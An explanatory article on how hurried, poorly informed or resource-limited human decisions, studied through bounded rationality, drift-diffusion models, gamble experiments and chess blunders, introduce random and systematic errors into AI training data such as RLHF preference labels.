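# Human decisions under time pressure, uncertainty and limited resources, and what they do to AI training data

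## How hurried or uninformed decisions become training data

Many AI systems learn from records of human decisions. A chess program can learn from the moves people played, a medical model from the tests doctors ordered, an image classifier from the labels people gave to photographs, and a chatbot from which of two answers people preferred. The people who made these decisions often had little time, lacked facts they needed, or had little reason to put effort into any one item. Since the middle of the twentieth century, economists and psychologists have studied how such conditions change what people choose. A model that learns to reproduce human choices learns from the mistaken ones too.

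How much harm a mistake does depends a good deal on whether other people make the same one. Combining several people's answers removes most of the damage when their mistakes fall on different items, but when they all make the same mistake, extra answers only make the wrong answer look better supported. Hurry can cause both kinds of error. Few studies trace the effects of a deadline through people's choices and the resulting dataset to a trained model, and most cover only one or two of these steps.

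### Optimal choices and good-enough ones

To call a hurried choice worse, we need a standard to compare it with. The optimal choice is the one that best serves the stated goal, judged by something independent of the person choosing, such as a biopsy result or an answer key. In economics, the usual standard is expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and the optimal choice is the option with the highest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a person who meets this standard perfectly as knowing every option, foreseeing every consequence and being able to solve the resulting optimization problem.

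Nobody is like that, and trying to be would often be silly. The encyclopedia quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. Strict theory requires the person to compute the digit, even if that costs more than the prize is worth. Guessing is then sensible, even though it falls short of the optimal choice. So the standard for scoring a choice can differ from the advice one would give the chooser, most of all when time is short.

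In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the all-knowing "economic man" with someone whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity that people really have. He later called this idea bounded rationality, which means deciding as well as limited time, information and mental capacity allow. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon argued that people fall short of perfect rationality because they do not know all the alternatives, are uncertain about outside events, and cannot calculate the consequences.

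Simon's best-known account of how people make decisions is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. In his 1955 example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The seller would do better with $25,000 than with $16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The acceptable level, which psychologists call the aspiration level, rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce.

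All this can be described as ordinary optimization that includes the cost of searching, as the economist George Stigler did for people shopping for a used car. Simon accepted that the mathematics can work out the same, but he objected that the shopper would then have to estimate the marginal costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complicated to work through.

Satisficing is one example of a heuristic, a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information. Heuristics make otherwise hopeless problems manageable. Simon estimated that in the middle of a chess game, eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for lines that led to clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each of the two positions he tried. Ignoring information doesn't always reduce accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of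 Philosophy reports that on small datasets, counting the features for and against a prediction is commonly more accurate than a statistical model with carefully fitted weights. Heuristics are a danger for training data because people who share one ignore the same information, and so make mistakes on the same items.

### Three kinds of shortage

People can fall short of the optimal choice because they lack time, information, or resources such as attention, money or energy. These shortages often occur together, but they affect decisions in different ways.

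A person short of time has the material for a better answer but has to stop before using it. A person short of information lacks whatever would settle the question, and an extra hour of thought may not help, as when a doctor cannot see last year's scan. A person with limited resources has both the time and the material, but using them takes too much effort. A tired doctor late in a shift may skim, and so may a worker who earns a few cents per item. Resource limits are of several kinds, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* treats limits of memory, visual perception and attention under separate headings. One shortage can also cause another, as when a deadline leaves no time to look something up.

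Researchers can vary these conditions one at a time in experiments with gambles, because they set the odds and the prizes. They can rarely do this with records of ordinary work. A simple mathematical model shows how two people with the same error rate may have made their errors for different reasons.

### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model describes a choice between two options as a noisy running count of evidence. It descends from a statistical procedure that Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War for deciding between two hypotheses as data come in. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff gave the model its modern form in 1978.

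1. The person begins with a running total of zero. Positive values favour option A and negative values favour option B.
2. Evidence arrives continuously. On average the total moves at a rate v, the drift, which is large when A is clearly better and zero when nothing separates the two. Random noise pushes the total up and down on top of that. With unit noise, and ignoring the stopping points for a moment, the total after a time t has mean vt and standard deviation √t.
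3. The person stops when the total first reaches +a or −a, choosing A in the first case and B in the second. The distance a is the evidence threshold.
4. The response time on a stopwatch also includes a stretch that has nothing to do with weighing the options, such as reading the screen and pressing the key.

When A is the right answer, two formulas follow. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give both in a slightly more general form:

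accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(va)

The function tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The unit of time is arbitrary. The table shows the formulas' results for several combinations of evidence and patience.

| Situation | Drift v | Threshold a | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence, no hurry | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
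| Good evidence, hurry | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Weak evidence, no hurry | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Weak evidence, extra patience | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| No evidence at all | 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

The first two rows show the speed-accuracy trade-off. Halving the threshold cuts the time by more than two thirds but raises the error rate from 12% to 27%, because a short run of misleading evidence is now enough to push the total to the wrong side. Bogacz and colleagues show that the model is the fastest possible rule for any given accuracy, so someone who already decides this way can go faster on the same evidence only by making more errors.

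In the second and third rows, a hurried person and a poorly informed one both get 73% right, but the poorly informed one takes four times as long. A dataset that holds only their answers doesn't show this difference. Taking much longer can make up for weak evidence (the fourth row), but it doesn't help when there is no evidence.

An imposed deadline reduces accuracy slightly more than a lower threshold that takes the same average time. If an experimenter stops everyone at time 0.76, the total has the right sign 81% of the time, compared with 88% for people who choose when to stop and take 0.76 on average. At 0.23, the figures are 68% and 73%. People who choose when to stop can decide quickly when the evidence comes in strongly and use the time they save on other decisions.

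Whether a low threshold is a mistake depends on whose goal is used to judge it. Bogacz and colleagues prove that, for a given task, a single threshold yields the most correct answers per unit of time. Suppose a worker earns money for each correct answer and waits one time unit between items. The worker gets 0.50 correct answers per unit of time with a threshold of a = 1 and 0.59 with a = 0.5, so the lower threshold earns more. If the wait is five units, the higher threshold earns more, with 0.153 correct answers per unit of time against 0.140. In the first case, the threshold that earns the worker more leaves the buyer of the labels with a 27% error rate. Participants in laboratory tasks tend to err on the careful side. Bogacz and colleagues suggest this is because setting the threshold a little too high loses less reward than setting it too low by the same amount.

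According to *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* (2021), the trade-off between speed and accuracy appears in humans, monkeys, rodents and insects, and in virtually all types of decision. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* (2025), participants working alone took 2.27 seconds on average and got 67.4% right, and those who took longer tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.57). But the participants differed in more than their pace. Their accuracy rose with the drift (how quickly they accumulated evidence) as well as with the threshold (how much evidence they needed before deciding).

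The standard view, that hurry only lowers the threshold, is less certain. *Distinct mechanisms mediate speed-accuracy adjustments in cortico-subthalamic networks* (2017), for example, supports it by fitting the model to judgements of moving dots and tying the threshold to the instruction to be fast or accurate. But the title of the 2021 paper reports speed effects that the model cannot reproduce if hurry changes only the threshold. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a continuing debate over whether thresholds shrink while a person deliberates, and adds that researchers understand choices among more than two options less well than choices between two.

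The model may also not apply well to slower decisions. *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* (2023) notes that researchers typically apply it to very fast choices between two options, with some exceptions that last several seconds. Reading two long chatbot answers takes minutes, so for that kind of work the model is best taken as a guide to the direction of an effect, and its exact percentages as illustrations.

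### How hurry can produce a lean

Hurry can make choices more biased as well as noisier. Suppose the two options are exactly equal (v = 0), but the person starts with the total at 0.2 instead of zero, a head start for A. With a = 1, the total has to climb 0.8 to reach A's threshold or fall 1.2 to reach B's. With no drift, the chance of reaching A first is the distance to B's threshold divided by the distance between the two thresholds, which is 1.2 / 2, or 60%. If hurry halves the threshold, the distances become 0.3 and 0.7, and the person picks A 70% of the time. The same head start has a larger effect because less evidence is needed to reach a threshold.

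This calculation assumes that the head start stays the same when the threshold falls. If the head start shrank in proportion, to 0.1, the person would still pick A 60% of the time.

A fixed head start has some theoretical support. If people have learned that one answer is right more often than the other, their best head start is the logarithm of the odds divided by 2v, a formula that Bogacz and colleagues take from Ward Edwards. The formula does not include the threshold, so the best head start does not depend on it. With v = 1 and an answer that is right 60% of the time, the formula gives almost exactly 0.2. The person in the example could therefore have learned a reasonable habit on ordinary items and carried it over to ties. Bogacz and colleagues used three published experiments to compare the formula with a rival that gives half the head start. The data were closer to Edwards's formula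 in all three, and they report a statistically significant difference in one. Those experiments varied how often each answer was correct, so they do not directly show that a head start stays fixed when people hurry.

Bias can also enter through the evidence itself, if a person keeps reading neutral details as slightly favourable to A. Hurry weakens this kind of bias because it has less time to build up. A false drift of 0.2 between equal options leads to A 60% of the time at a = 1 but only 55% at a = 0.5. Bogacz and colleagues report that both kinds of bias occur. In an experiment that mixed easy and hard items, Ratcliff and colleagues could fit the choices only by letting both the starting point and the drift shift towards the more common answer. Hurry therefore strengthens the biases people bring to an item but weakens those that develop while they look at it.

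The head start also matters on items with a right answer. With v = 1 and the same head start of 0.2, people at a = 1 are right 93% of the time when the head start points to the correct option and 81% when it points to the wrong one. Hurrying, which lowers a to 0.5, reduces accuracy by 6 points to 87% on the first kind of item and by 29 points to 52% on the second.

### Random and systematic error

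Dataset builders often ask several annotators (people who label, write, compare or grade items for training or testing a model) about the same item and keep the majority answer. Whether this helps depends on how the errors are distributed among the annotators.

Let five annotators each be wrong on 20% of items, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when three or more of them err together, and the chance of that is

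10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 5.8%. With fifteen annotators it drops to about 0.4%. Now let the same five people be wrong on 20% of items as before, except that all of them fail on the same items. The majority is wrong on 20%, and it stays at 20% with fifteen annotators or a thousand. Each annotator has exactly the same accuracy in both cases. The first pattern is random error, which varies independently between people and tends to cancel. The second is systematic error, which leans the same way across people or occasions.

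A puzzle by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman illustrates the second pattern. People read about Linda, who is outspoken and cared about social justice as a student, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A majority vote on this item gives the wrong answer, and adding annotators makes that result more certain. Agreement between annotators, which dataset builders often take as a sign of quality, would be high.

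Real errors usually fall somewhere between the two patterns, as the head start shows. When it points to the wrong option, five unhurried annotators (threshold 1) produce a wrong majority on about 5% of items, while five hurried annotators (threshold 0.5) produce one on 46%. When it points to the right option, the hurried group's majority is wrong on only about 2% of items, so nearly all the errors that survive the vote are in the direction of the head start. In principle, a much larger hurried panel would still correct these errors, because each annotator is slightly more likely to be right than wrong (52%) on items where the head start is misleading. If the head start is raised to 0.25, individual accuracy on those items drops to 46%, and adding annotators then makes a wrong majority more likely.

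Random errors in training data mainly increase the number of examples a model needs to find the underlying pattern, but systematic errors are themselves a pattern, so the model will learn them too.

### From a choice to a training example

Decisions enter training data by several routes. Some are recorded behaviour, such as game moves or prescriptions, that people produced for their own purposes and a developer later collected. Others are labels, which annotators use to assign items to categories, sometimes by accepting or correcting a machine's suggestion. Annotators also write examples from scratch, such as a test question and its answer. They pick the better of two outputs, or grade a single output with a score or a pass or fail verdict.

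The drift-diffusion model best fits comparisons and two-way labels. Satisficing better describes writing a question, because the writer stops at the first acceptable sentence rather than accumulating evidence toward one of two thresholds. In either case, the dataset usually records the choice but not the conditions under which it was made. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) points out that response times take almost no effort to collect, yet developers leave them largely unused.

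Comparisons are especially important because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training chatbots, relies on them. A language model produces two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each response a numerical score, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its responses score highly. Some methods train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Both approaches need an assumption about how annotators' choices relate to the value of the responses.

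The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. If response A has the score r(A) and response B has r(B), then

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

The rationality parameter β (beta) measures how reliably choices follow differences in value. An annotator with β = 0 chooses at random, while one with a very high β almost always picks the better response, even if it is only slightly better.

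This is the accuracy formula of the drift-diffusion model with different symbols. Sawarni and colleagues note that their version of the model reduces exactly to Bradley-Terry if one ignores the response times. If the drift is the difference in value between the two responses, β equals 2a, where a is the threshold, so β rises with the threshold. A patient annotator with a = 1 has a β of 2, and a hurried one with a = 0.5 has a β of 1. This result is derived from the drift-diffusion model, so it holds for real annotators only as far as the model does.

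If the developer does not know that the annotators hurried, the reward model will underestimate how much better one response is than another. Suppose response A is better than response B by 1 point and the developer assumes β = 2. Patient annotators choose A 88% of the time, and the reward model learns the correct difference of 1. Hurried annotators choose A 73% of the time, and the reward model learns a difference of 0.5. If everyone hurried equally on every prompt, all the differences shrink by the same factor and the order of the responses stays the same. If they hurried on only some kinds of prompt, the scores are no longer comparable across prompts.

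A head start does more harm. Suppose annotators who skim give a head start of 0.2 to the longer of two equally good answers. At a = 1, they pick the longer answer 60% of the time, and the reward model assigns it a false advantage of 0.20. At a = 0.5, they pick it 70% of the time and the false advantage grows to 0.42, nearly as large as the 0.5 that the reward model now assigns to a real difference of 1 point. The developer could cancel out a head start for the answer on the left by shuffling the sides, but shuffling doesn't remove a head start for the longer answer.

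The standard practice of fixing one β for a whole dataset cannot represent this. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats every departure from the true scores as uniform random noise. They propose setting β separately for each comparison and lowering it when a language model judges that the annotator's choice probably reflects a cognitive bias. A lower β gives the suspect choice less weight, but β never goes below zero, so the method cannot reverse a wrong preference. Horter and colleagues report that chatbots trained this way favour biased answers significantly less often. They name time pressure among the causes of biased judgement, but they simulated the bias instead of collecting choices from hurried people. By default, they marked the biased response as the preferred one in three comparisons out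 of four. Their experiments therefore test how biased comparisons affect a trained model, but do not measure how often real deadlines produce such comparisons.

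## Choices between gambles under deadlines, missing information and scarcity

Psychologists often study choice with gambles because they can show the odds and prizes on a screen and calculate which option is worth most. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) gave students at Duke University sets of four gambles. The gambles in each set depended on the same four events and differed only in their payoffs.

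| | Event 1 (20%) | Event 2 (4%) | Event 3 (7%) | Event 4 (69%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $6.86 | $1.18 | $4.96 | $0.84 | $2.35 |
| Gamble 2 | $1.38 | $3.34 | $8.49 | $2.91 | $3.01 |
| Gamble 3 | $8.04 | $1.07 | $0.54 | $6.85 | $6.42 |
| Gamble 4 | $1.00 | $0.72 | $0.71 | $8.47 | $6.12 |

The last column comes from the full weighting rule, which is the expected-utility calculation applied to dollar payoffs. For Gamble 3, the rule gives 0.20 × 8.04 + 0.04 × 1.07 + 0.07 × 0.54 + 0.69 × 6.85 = 6.42, the highest of the four.

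A person using the much simpler lexicographic rule finds the most likely event and picks the gamble that pays most if that event happens. Here that is Gamble 4, which is worth 29 cents less than the best choice. Picking at random would be worth $4.47 on average. The lexicographic rule requires eight numbers from the screen (four probabilities and four payoffs) and no arithmetic. Full weighting requires 16 multiplications, and 32 numbers if the person looks up each probability again for each gamble.

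Suppose a deadline leaves time to fully weigh only two of the gambles, taken in random order, and the person picks the better one. Averaged over the six possible pairs, this yields $5.75, less than the $6.12 from the one-attribute rule. With time for three gambles, full weighting yields $6.34 and again does better. So in this example the simpler rule is better if the deadline falls before the third gamble is finished. A person interrupted during full weighting may not have reached the best gamble, whereas someone using the one-attribute rule looks at every gamble, if only briefly.

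Payne and colleagues tested this more widely in a computer simulation, running ten decision rules on 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions. They measured time in elementary steps, such as reading a number or comparing two, and treated all steps as equally long. The table shows some of their results on a scale where 0% is random choice and 100% is full weighting with no time limit. The probabilities differ widely in the first three columns of figures, as in the example, and are similar in the last.

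| Rule | 150 steps | 100 steps | 50 steps | 50 steps, similar probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighting | 91% | 80% | 28% | 28% |
| One attribute | 90% | 90% | 59% | 47% |
| Elimination by aspects | 76% | 73% | 65% | 49% |
| Equal weighting | 66% | 65% | 55% | 72% |

Elimination by aspects starts with the most important attribute, discards every option that falls below a cutoff on it, and moves on to the next attribute. Equal weighting adds up the payoffs and ignores the probabilities. Under the tightest time limit, all three shortcuts beat the interrupted calculation, but which one does best depends on the problem. To stay accurate in a hurry, a person therefore has to notice what kind of problem it is and switch to the rule that suits it.

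### How people adapt to a deadline

People do some of this switching. In the first experiment by Payne and colleagues, 16 students each made 40 choices, half of them with a 15-second limit. Without a limit, students in pilot studies had taken about 50 seconds per choice. Boxes hid the numbers until the student moved the cursor over them, so the computer could record what each student looked at and for how long.

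Under the deadline, the students opened 16.7 boxes per problem instead of 35.0, and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. The share of their time spent on the most likely event rose from 37% to 40%. They also compared gambles on one event at a time somewhat more often, as someone using a one-attribute rule would, instead of reading through one gamble after another. This last change was small and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), but the change in a second measure, how unevenly they spread their time across the attributes, was significant.

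A second experiment gave ten other students 25 seconds. They too read faster, but they showed only weak signs of concentrating on the important numbers and no sign of changing their strategy. Payne and colleagues concluded that people respond to a tightening deadline first by speeding up, then by filtering the information, and only then by changing their strategy. That order is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between two small groups, and nobody in the study faced a series of ever shorter deadlines.

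After practice, the deadline no longer measurably lowered students' scores. On the same scale from random choice to the best available gamble, students with 15 seconds scored 33% in the first half of the session and 63% in the second. Without a deadline, they scored 63% and 61%. An experienced worker's hurried choices may therefore be much better than a newcomer's, so a dataset that pools the two may vary widely in quality.

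People adapt less well when the conditions conflict. In the experiments in *When time is money*, participants were under opportunity-cost time pressure, which means they had no deadline, but taking longer cost them money. Those told to put accuracy first had a lower expected payoff than those told to save effort, so asking people to be careful can backfire under this kind of pressure.

### Does hurry change people's taste for risk?

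A deadline might also make people bolder or more cautious. In *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017) ran four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Participants chose between a sure amount and a 50% chance of a larger one, such as €4 or a coin flip for €10. Some had to answer within 7 seconds, while others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering.

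When choosing between possible gains, the hurried group gambled 61% of the time and the delayed group 67%. When choosing between possible losses, the hurried group gambled 53% of the time and the delayed group 46%. In nearly all these problems, the gamble's expected value was at least as high as the sure amount for gains and no higher than the sure amount for losses, so both differences tended to lower the hurried group's expected earnings. The difference for losses was statistically significant in all four experiments. The difference for gains was weaker and did not appear in the last experiment.

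These percentages reflect both taste for risk and noise, because a person who chooses more erratically also gambles closer to half the time. Kirchler and colleagues therefore fitted a model that estimates the two separately. The inverse of its noise parameter is the β of the Bradley-Terry model, here measured per dollar. For gains, β was 1.13 in the hurried group and 1.61 in the delayed group, and for losses it was 0.94 and 1.21. This is direct evidence that people who answer quickly respond less reliably to differences in value.

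After accounting for noise, the model still showed a small difference in taste for risk between the hurried and delayed groups. According to the fitted curves, the hurried group considered a 50% chance of losing $10 as bad as losing $4.06 for certain, while the delayed group considered it as bad as losing $4.42. For a 50% chance of winning $10, the equivalent sure gains were $4.58 for the hurried group and $4.72 for the delayed group.

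It is less clear that hurry caused them. The last experiment included a third group with no time rule. For losses, this group and the hurried group both gambled 45% of the time, while the delayed group gambled 40% of the time. At least for losses, the forced wait seems to have made people more cautious, while the deadline seems not to have changed how often they gambled. The deadline did make choices noisier than having no time rule, although for losses this difference was not quite significant.

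An earlier paper, *Tempus fugit* (Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann, 2013), reported a different result: time pressure made people more cautious about losses and had no effect on choices about gains. Kirchler and colleagues point out that this study was smaller than theirs, gave people only 4 seconds, used more complicated gambles and did not separate noise in people's choices from their taste for risk. These are reasonable grounds for giving it less weight, but they don't settle the question, because the larger study compared hurried people with unconstrained ones in only one of its four experiments. The finding that time pressure adds noise is well supported, but it is too early to correct a dataset for a particular lean towards or away from risk on the assumption that hurry produced it.

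### When people have to learn the odds

In all these experiments people could read the odds off the screen. Outside the laboratory they more often have to estimate the odds from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two situations with 100 students at the Technion in Israel and six pairs of gambles. Half the students read a description of each gamble. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

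One pair offered a choice between an 80% chance of 4 points and a certain 3 points. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, and 36% of the students who read the description took it, compared with 88% of those who sampled. Across the six pairs, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. The students who read descriptions chose as if the rare outcome (in the pair above, the 20% chance of nothing) were more likely than it was, while those who sampled chose as if it were less likely.

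Much of this follows from how little the students sampled. They typically drew about 15 outcomes per problem, about seven from each button. If an outcome has a 10% chance of appearing, the probability of never seeing it in seven draws is 0.9⁷, or 48%. Averaged across the problems, 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. The students also gave more weight to their most recent draws, which were unlikely to include a rare outcome. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, and the first half predicted 59%.

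Combining people's answers may not cancel out these errors. Each student's draws are independent of everyone else's, but small samples tend to miss rare outcomes, so most people err in the same direction. With five draws each, 59% of people never see an outcome that has a 10% chance. If they all vote on whether it can happen, the majority will say no. Pooling their draws would solve the problem, since 100 people with five draws each will have seen the outcome about 50 times between them, but a dataset of final answers alone doesn't include those draws.

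Later work confirmed the gap but found that its size varies a good deal. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. By its simpler measure, the gap averaged 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure amount, and it nearly vanished when both options were gambles. When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases. Small samples explained most of the gap, but some remained when people's samples matched the true odds, so missing information is not the whole cause.

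### Money worries and mental capacity

The third kind of shortage is the hardest to study, since researchers can't make people poor for an experiment. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), Anandi Mani, Sendhil Mullainathan, Eldar Shafir and Jiaying Zhao asked shoppers in a New Jersey mall to think about how they would pay for a car repair, then tested them on abstract puzzles and a task that required quick, controlled responses. Richer and poorer shoppers did about equally well when the imagined repair was cheap, but the poorer ones did clearly worse when it cost $1,500. The researchers also found that the same sugarcane farmers in India did better on tests after the harvest, when they had been paid, than before it, when money was short. Their explanation was that worrying about money uses up attention that people need for other things.

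The psychologists Jelte Wicherts and Annemarie Zand Scholten objected that the mall analysis had divided shoppers into just two groups, rich and poor. When they used the recorded incomes instead, the key result was no longer statistically significant. Mani and colleagues replied that the result still held when they combined the data from their experiments.

Evidence from other teams has been mixed. Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang (2016) randomly assigned low-income Americans to take a survey either before or after payday. People who had not yet been paid were more impatient about money, but they did no worse on the cognitive tests and were no more or less willing to take risks. In 2021, Michael O'Donnell and colleagues reran 20 studies of the psychology of scarcity, and some clearly replicated while others clearly failed. Being reminded about money in an experiment also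 differs from living in poverty for years, so a failure to replicate the effect of a reminder is only weak evidence about the effects of poverty.

Many people who label data for AI companies are paid very little, but research doesn't support a general assumption that their financial worries damage the labels. Low pay may matter more because it rewards working fast, an incentive that would affect a rich worker too.

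### What counts as a deviation

So far a good choice has meant one with a high expected value. Payne and colleagues themselves call this a first approximation, because it leaves out differences between people. Someone who takes 3 points for certain over an 80% chance of 4 may dislike risk. That choice can be sensible for a person who makes it once, even if it is worse for a company that places thousands of such bets.

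The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a more basic objection. He distinguishes risk, where all the outcomes and their probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Under risk, one can calculate the best choice, and a shortcut can at most equal it. Under uncertainty, the calculation needs weights estimated from past cases, and with few cases the estimates are unreliable. A rule that ignores the weights makes the same kind of error every time, but it avoids fitting chance patterns in the data. The simple rule predicts better if its constant error is smaller than the error caused by bad estimates.

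In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared two methods on 20 real prediction problems, such as which of two cities has more homeless people. Multiple regression weighs all the evidence, while a rule called take-the-best decides on the first clue that separates the two options. Regression was right slightly more often on the cases it had learned from (77% against 75%), but take-the-best was right more often on new cases (71% against 68%). In this sort of problem, a person who ignores most of the evidence may look irrational compared with the regression and still be right more often.

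How strong this result is depends on what the heuristics are compared with. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018) compared such heuristics with statistical methods that use all the evidence but restrain the estimated weights. One of these methods did best. They argue that ignoring evidence can be a good way to avoid overreacting to it, but that a gentler correction is usually better. That argument is fair for computers, but a person with a few seconds and no calculator may not be able to make the gentler correction.

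Deviating from expected value on a gamble with printed odds and payoffs is a mistake if the goal is to earn as much as possible on average. But in an uncertain situation, a person who deviates from a statistical model may not be making a mistake. Researchers can judge this only from the eventual outcome, which many datasets don't record.

### Models that are meant to copy people

Some models are built to predict what people will do, including their mistakes. A psychologist might use one to test a theory of choice, and an economist might use one to predict how people will respond to a new insurance plan.

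Joshua Peterson, David Bourgin and colleagues (2021) built choices13k, a dataset of choices between gambles. They recruited about 15,000 people online to choose between gambles in more than 13,000 problems, then trained neural networks to predict how often people would pick each option. The networks predicted better than the established theories of risky choice. In the most successful model, people could treat payoffs and probabilities differently depending on the problem, which fits with Payne and colleagues' observation that their students switched between rules.

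Tobias Thomas, Dominik Straub and colleagues (2024) compared the choices of online participants in choices13k with those from a laboratory study, on problems where one gamble was plainly at least as good as the other whatever happened. The online participants split more evenly between the two gambles, and the researchers suspected that they were choosing more erratically. When the researchers added noise to the predictions of a network trained on the laboratory data, it predicted choices13k better than any other model not trained on that dataset. If this explanation is right, a network trained on choices13k learns some of the online participants' inattention as though it were part of how humans weigh risks.

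Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) compiled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. It includes choices13k as well as decisions from description and from experience. (Data on decisions from experience are also freely available in *Multi-publication data set on experienced-based and description-based risky choice* (2018), which contains the data from the 28 publications in Wulff and colleagues' analysis.) Binz and colleagues used Psych-101 to train Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than the specialised models psychologists had built for that task. It also did well on some experiments with a new cover story or a changed structure.

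Critics accept much of Centaur's predictive success but doubt that it amounts to a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur a memory test in which people can repeat about seven digits, and it could repeat as many as 256. A system that shared the human limits behind the choices should fail where people fail. Other researchers, led by Sabrina Namazova, had Centaur complete experiments on its own instead of predicting each choice from a real person's earlier ones, and its behaviour then differed from that of human participants. Part of Centaur's accuracy may come from picking up a particular person's habits from their earlier choices. These are serious problems for anyone who hopes to use Centaur in place of human participants.

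The same data can badly mislead a model whose job is to give advice. Suppose a developer trains a reward model, with β set to 1, on choices between an 80% chance of 4 points and 3 points for certain. Of the students who read the description, 36% took the gamble, so a model trained on their choices would score it 0.58 below the sure 3 points. Of the students who sampled, 88% took it, and a model trained on their choices would score it 1.99 above. Both models would have learned their data correctly, but they would give opposite advice about the same gamble, which is worth 3.2 points on average in both cases.

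When the odds are known, the developer can avoid this by calculating the value of each option and using people's choices only to learn how much risk they want to take. Their choices are hard to interpret, though, because dislike of risk and a misjudged probability can lead to the same choice. When the odds are unknown, the developer needs a record of how past decisions turned out.

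## Chess moves made under the clock

In chess, researchers can often tell which choices were mistakes without waiting to see how they turned out. Each player has limited time for the game and decides how much of it to spend on each move. Chess websites store the moves, often with clock readings, and developers have trained models on billions of these moves.

### What counts as a blunder

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so every position has a true value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly: a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. No computer can work this out for most positions, but programmers have done it for every position with only a few pieces left and stored the results in a table called a tablebase. They start from positions where the game is over, such as checkmates, and work backwards, filling in the value of each position that leads to one they have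 already solved.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase, which gives the true value of positions with six or fewer pieces. They define a blunder as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, for the player who makes it. A chess engine, a program that searches ahead and estimates who is winning, can judge any position, and the best engines play far better than any human. But an engine's estimates are not guaranteed to be correct, and it may prefer one move to another when both lead to the same result.

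Anderson and colleagues took about 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server and selected the positions that the tablebase covers. They left out positions where the player to move was already lost, since no move could make those worse. This gave them 24.6 million decisions, and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players added another 880,000. Only the amateur records include clock times. To study time, the researchers used the site's many three-minute games, in which each player has three minutes for all their moves.

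### Difficulty, skill and time

Anderson and colleagues measure the danger of a position by its blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. Someone moving at random would blunder at exactly this rate. Real players do much better, and a simple formula roughly reproduces how much better. If a position has n legal moves, b of them blunders, and a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, then

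blunder rate = b / (c × (n − b) + b)

The best fit is c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players. The table applies the formula to a position with 20 legal moves.

| Blunders among 20 moves | Random player | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 18 | 90% | 38% | 8% |
| 19 | 95% | 56% | 16% |

The number c works much like the rationality parameter β. If every blunder lowered the value of the player's position by one point, c would equal e^β, and β would be about 2.7 for the amateurs and 4.6 for the tournament players. The match is approximate because turning a win into a loss lowers the value more than turning it into a draw, and the formula treats the two alike.

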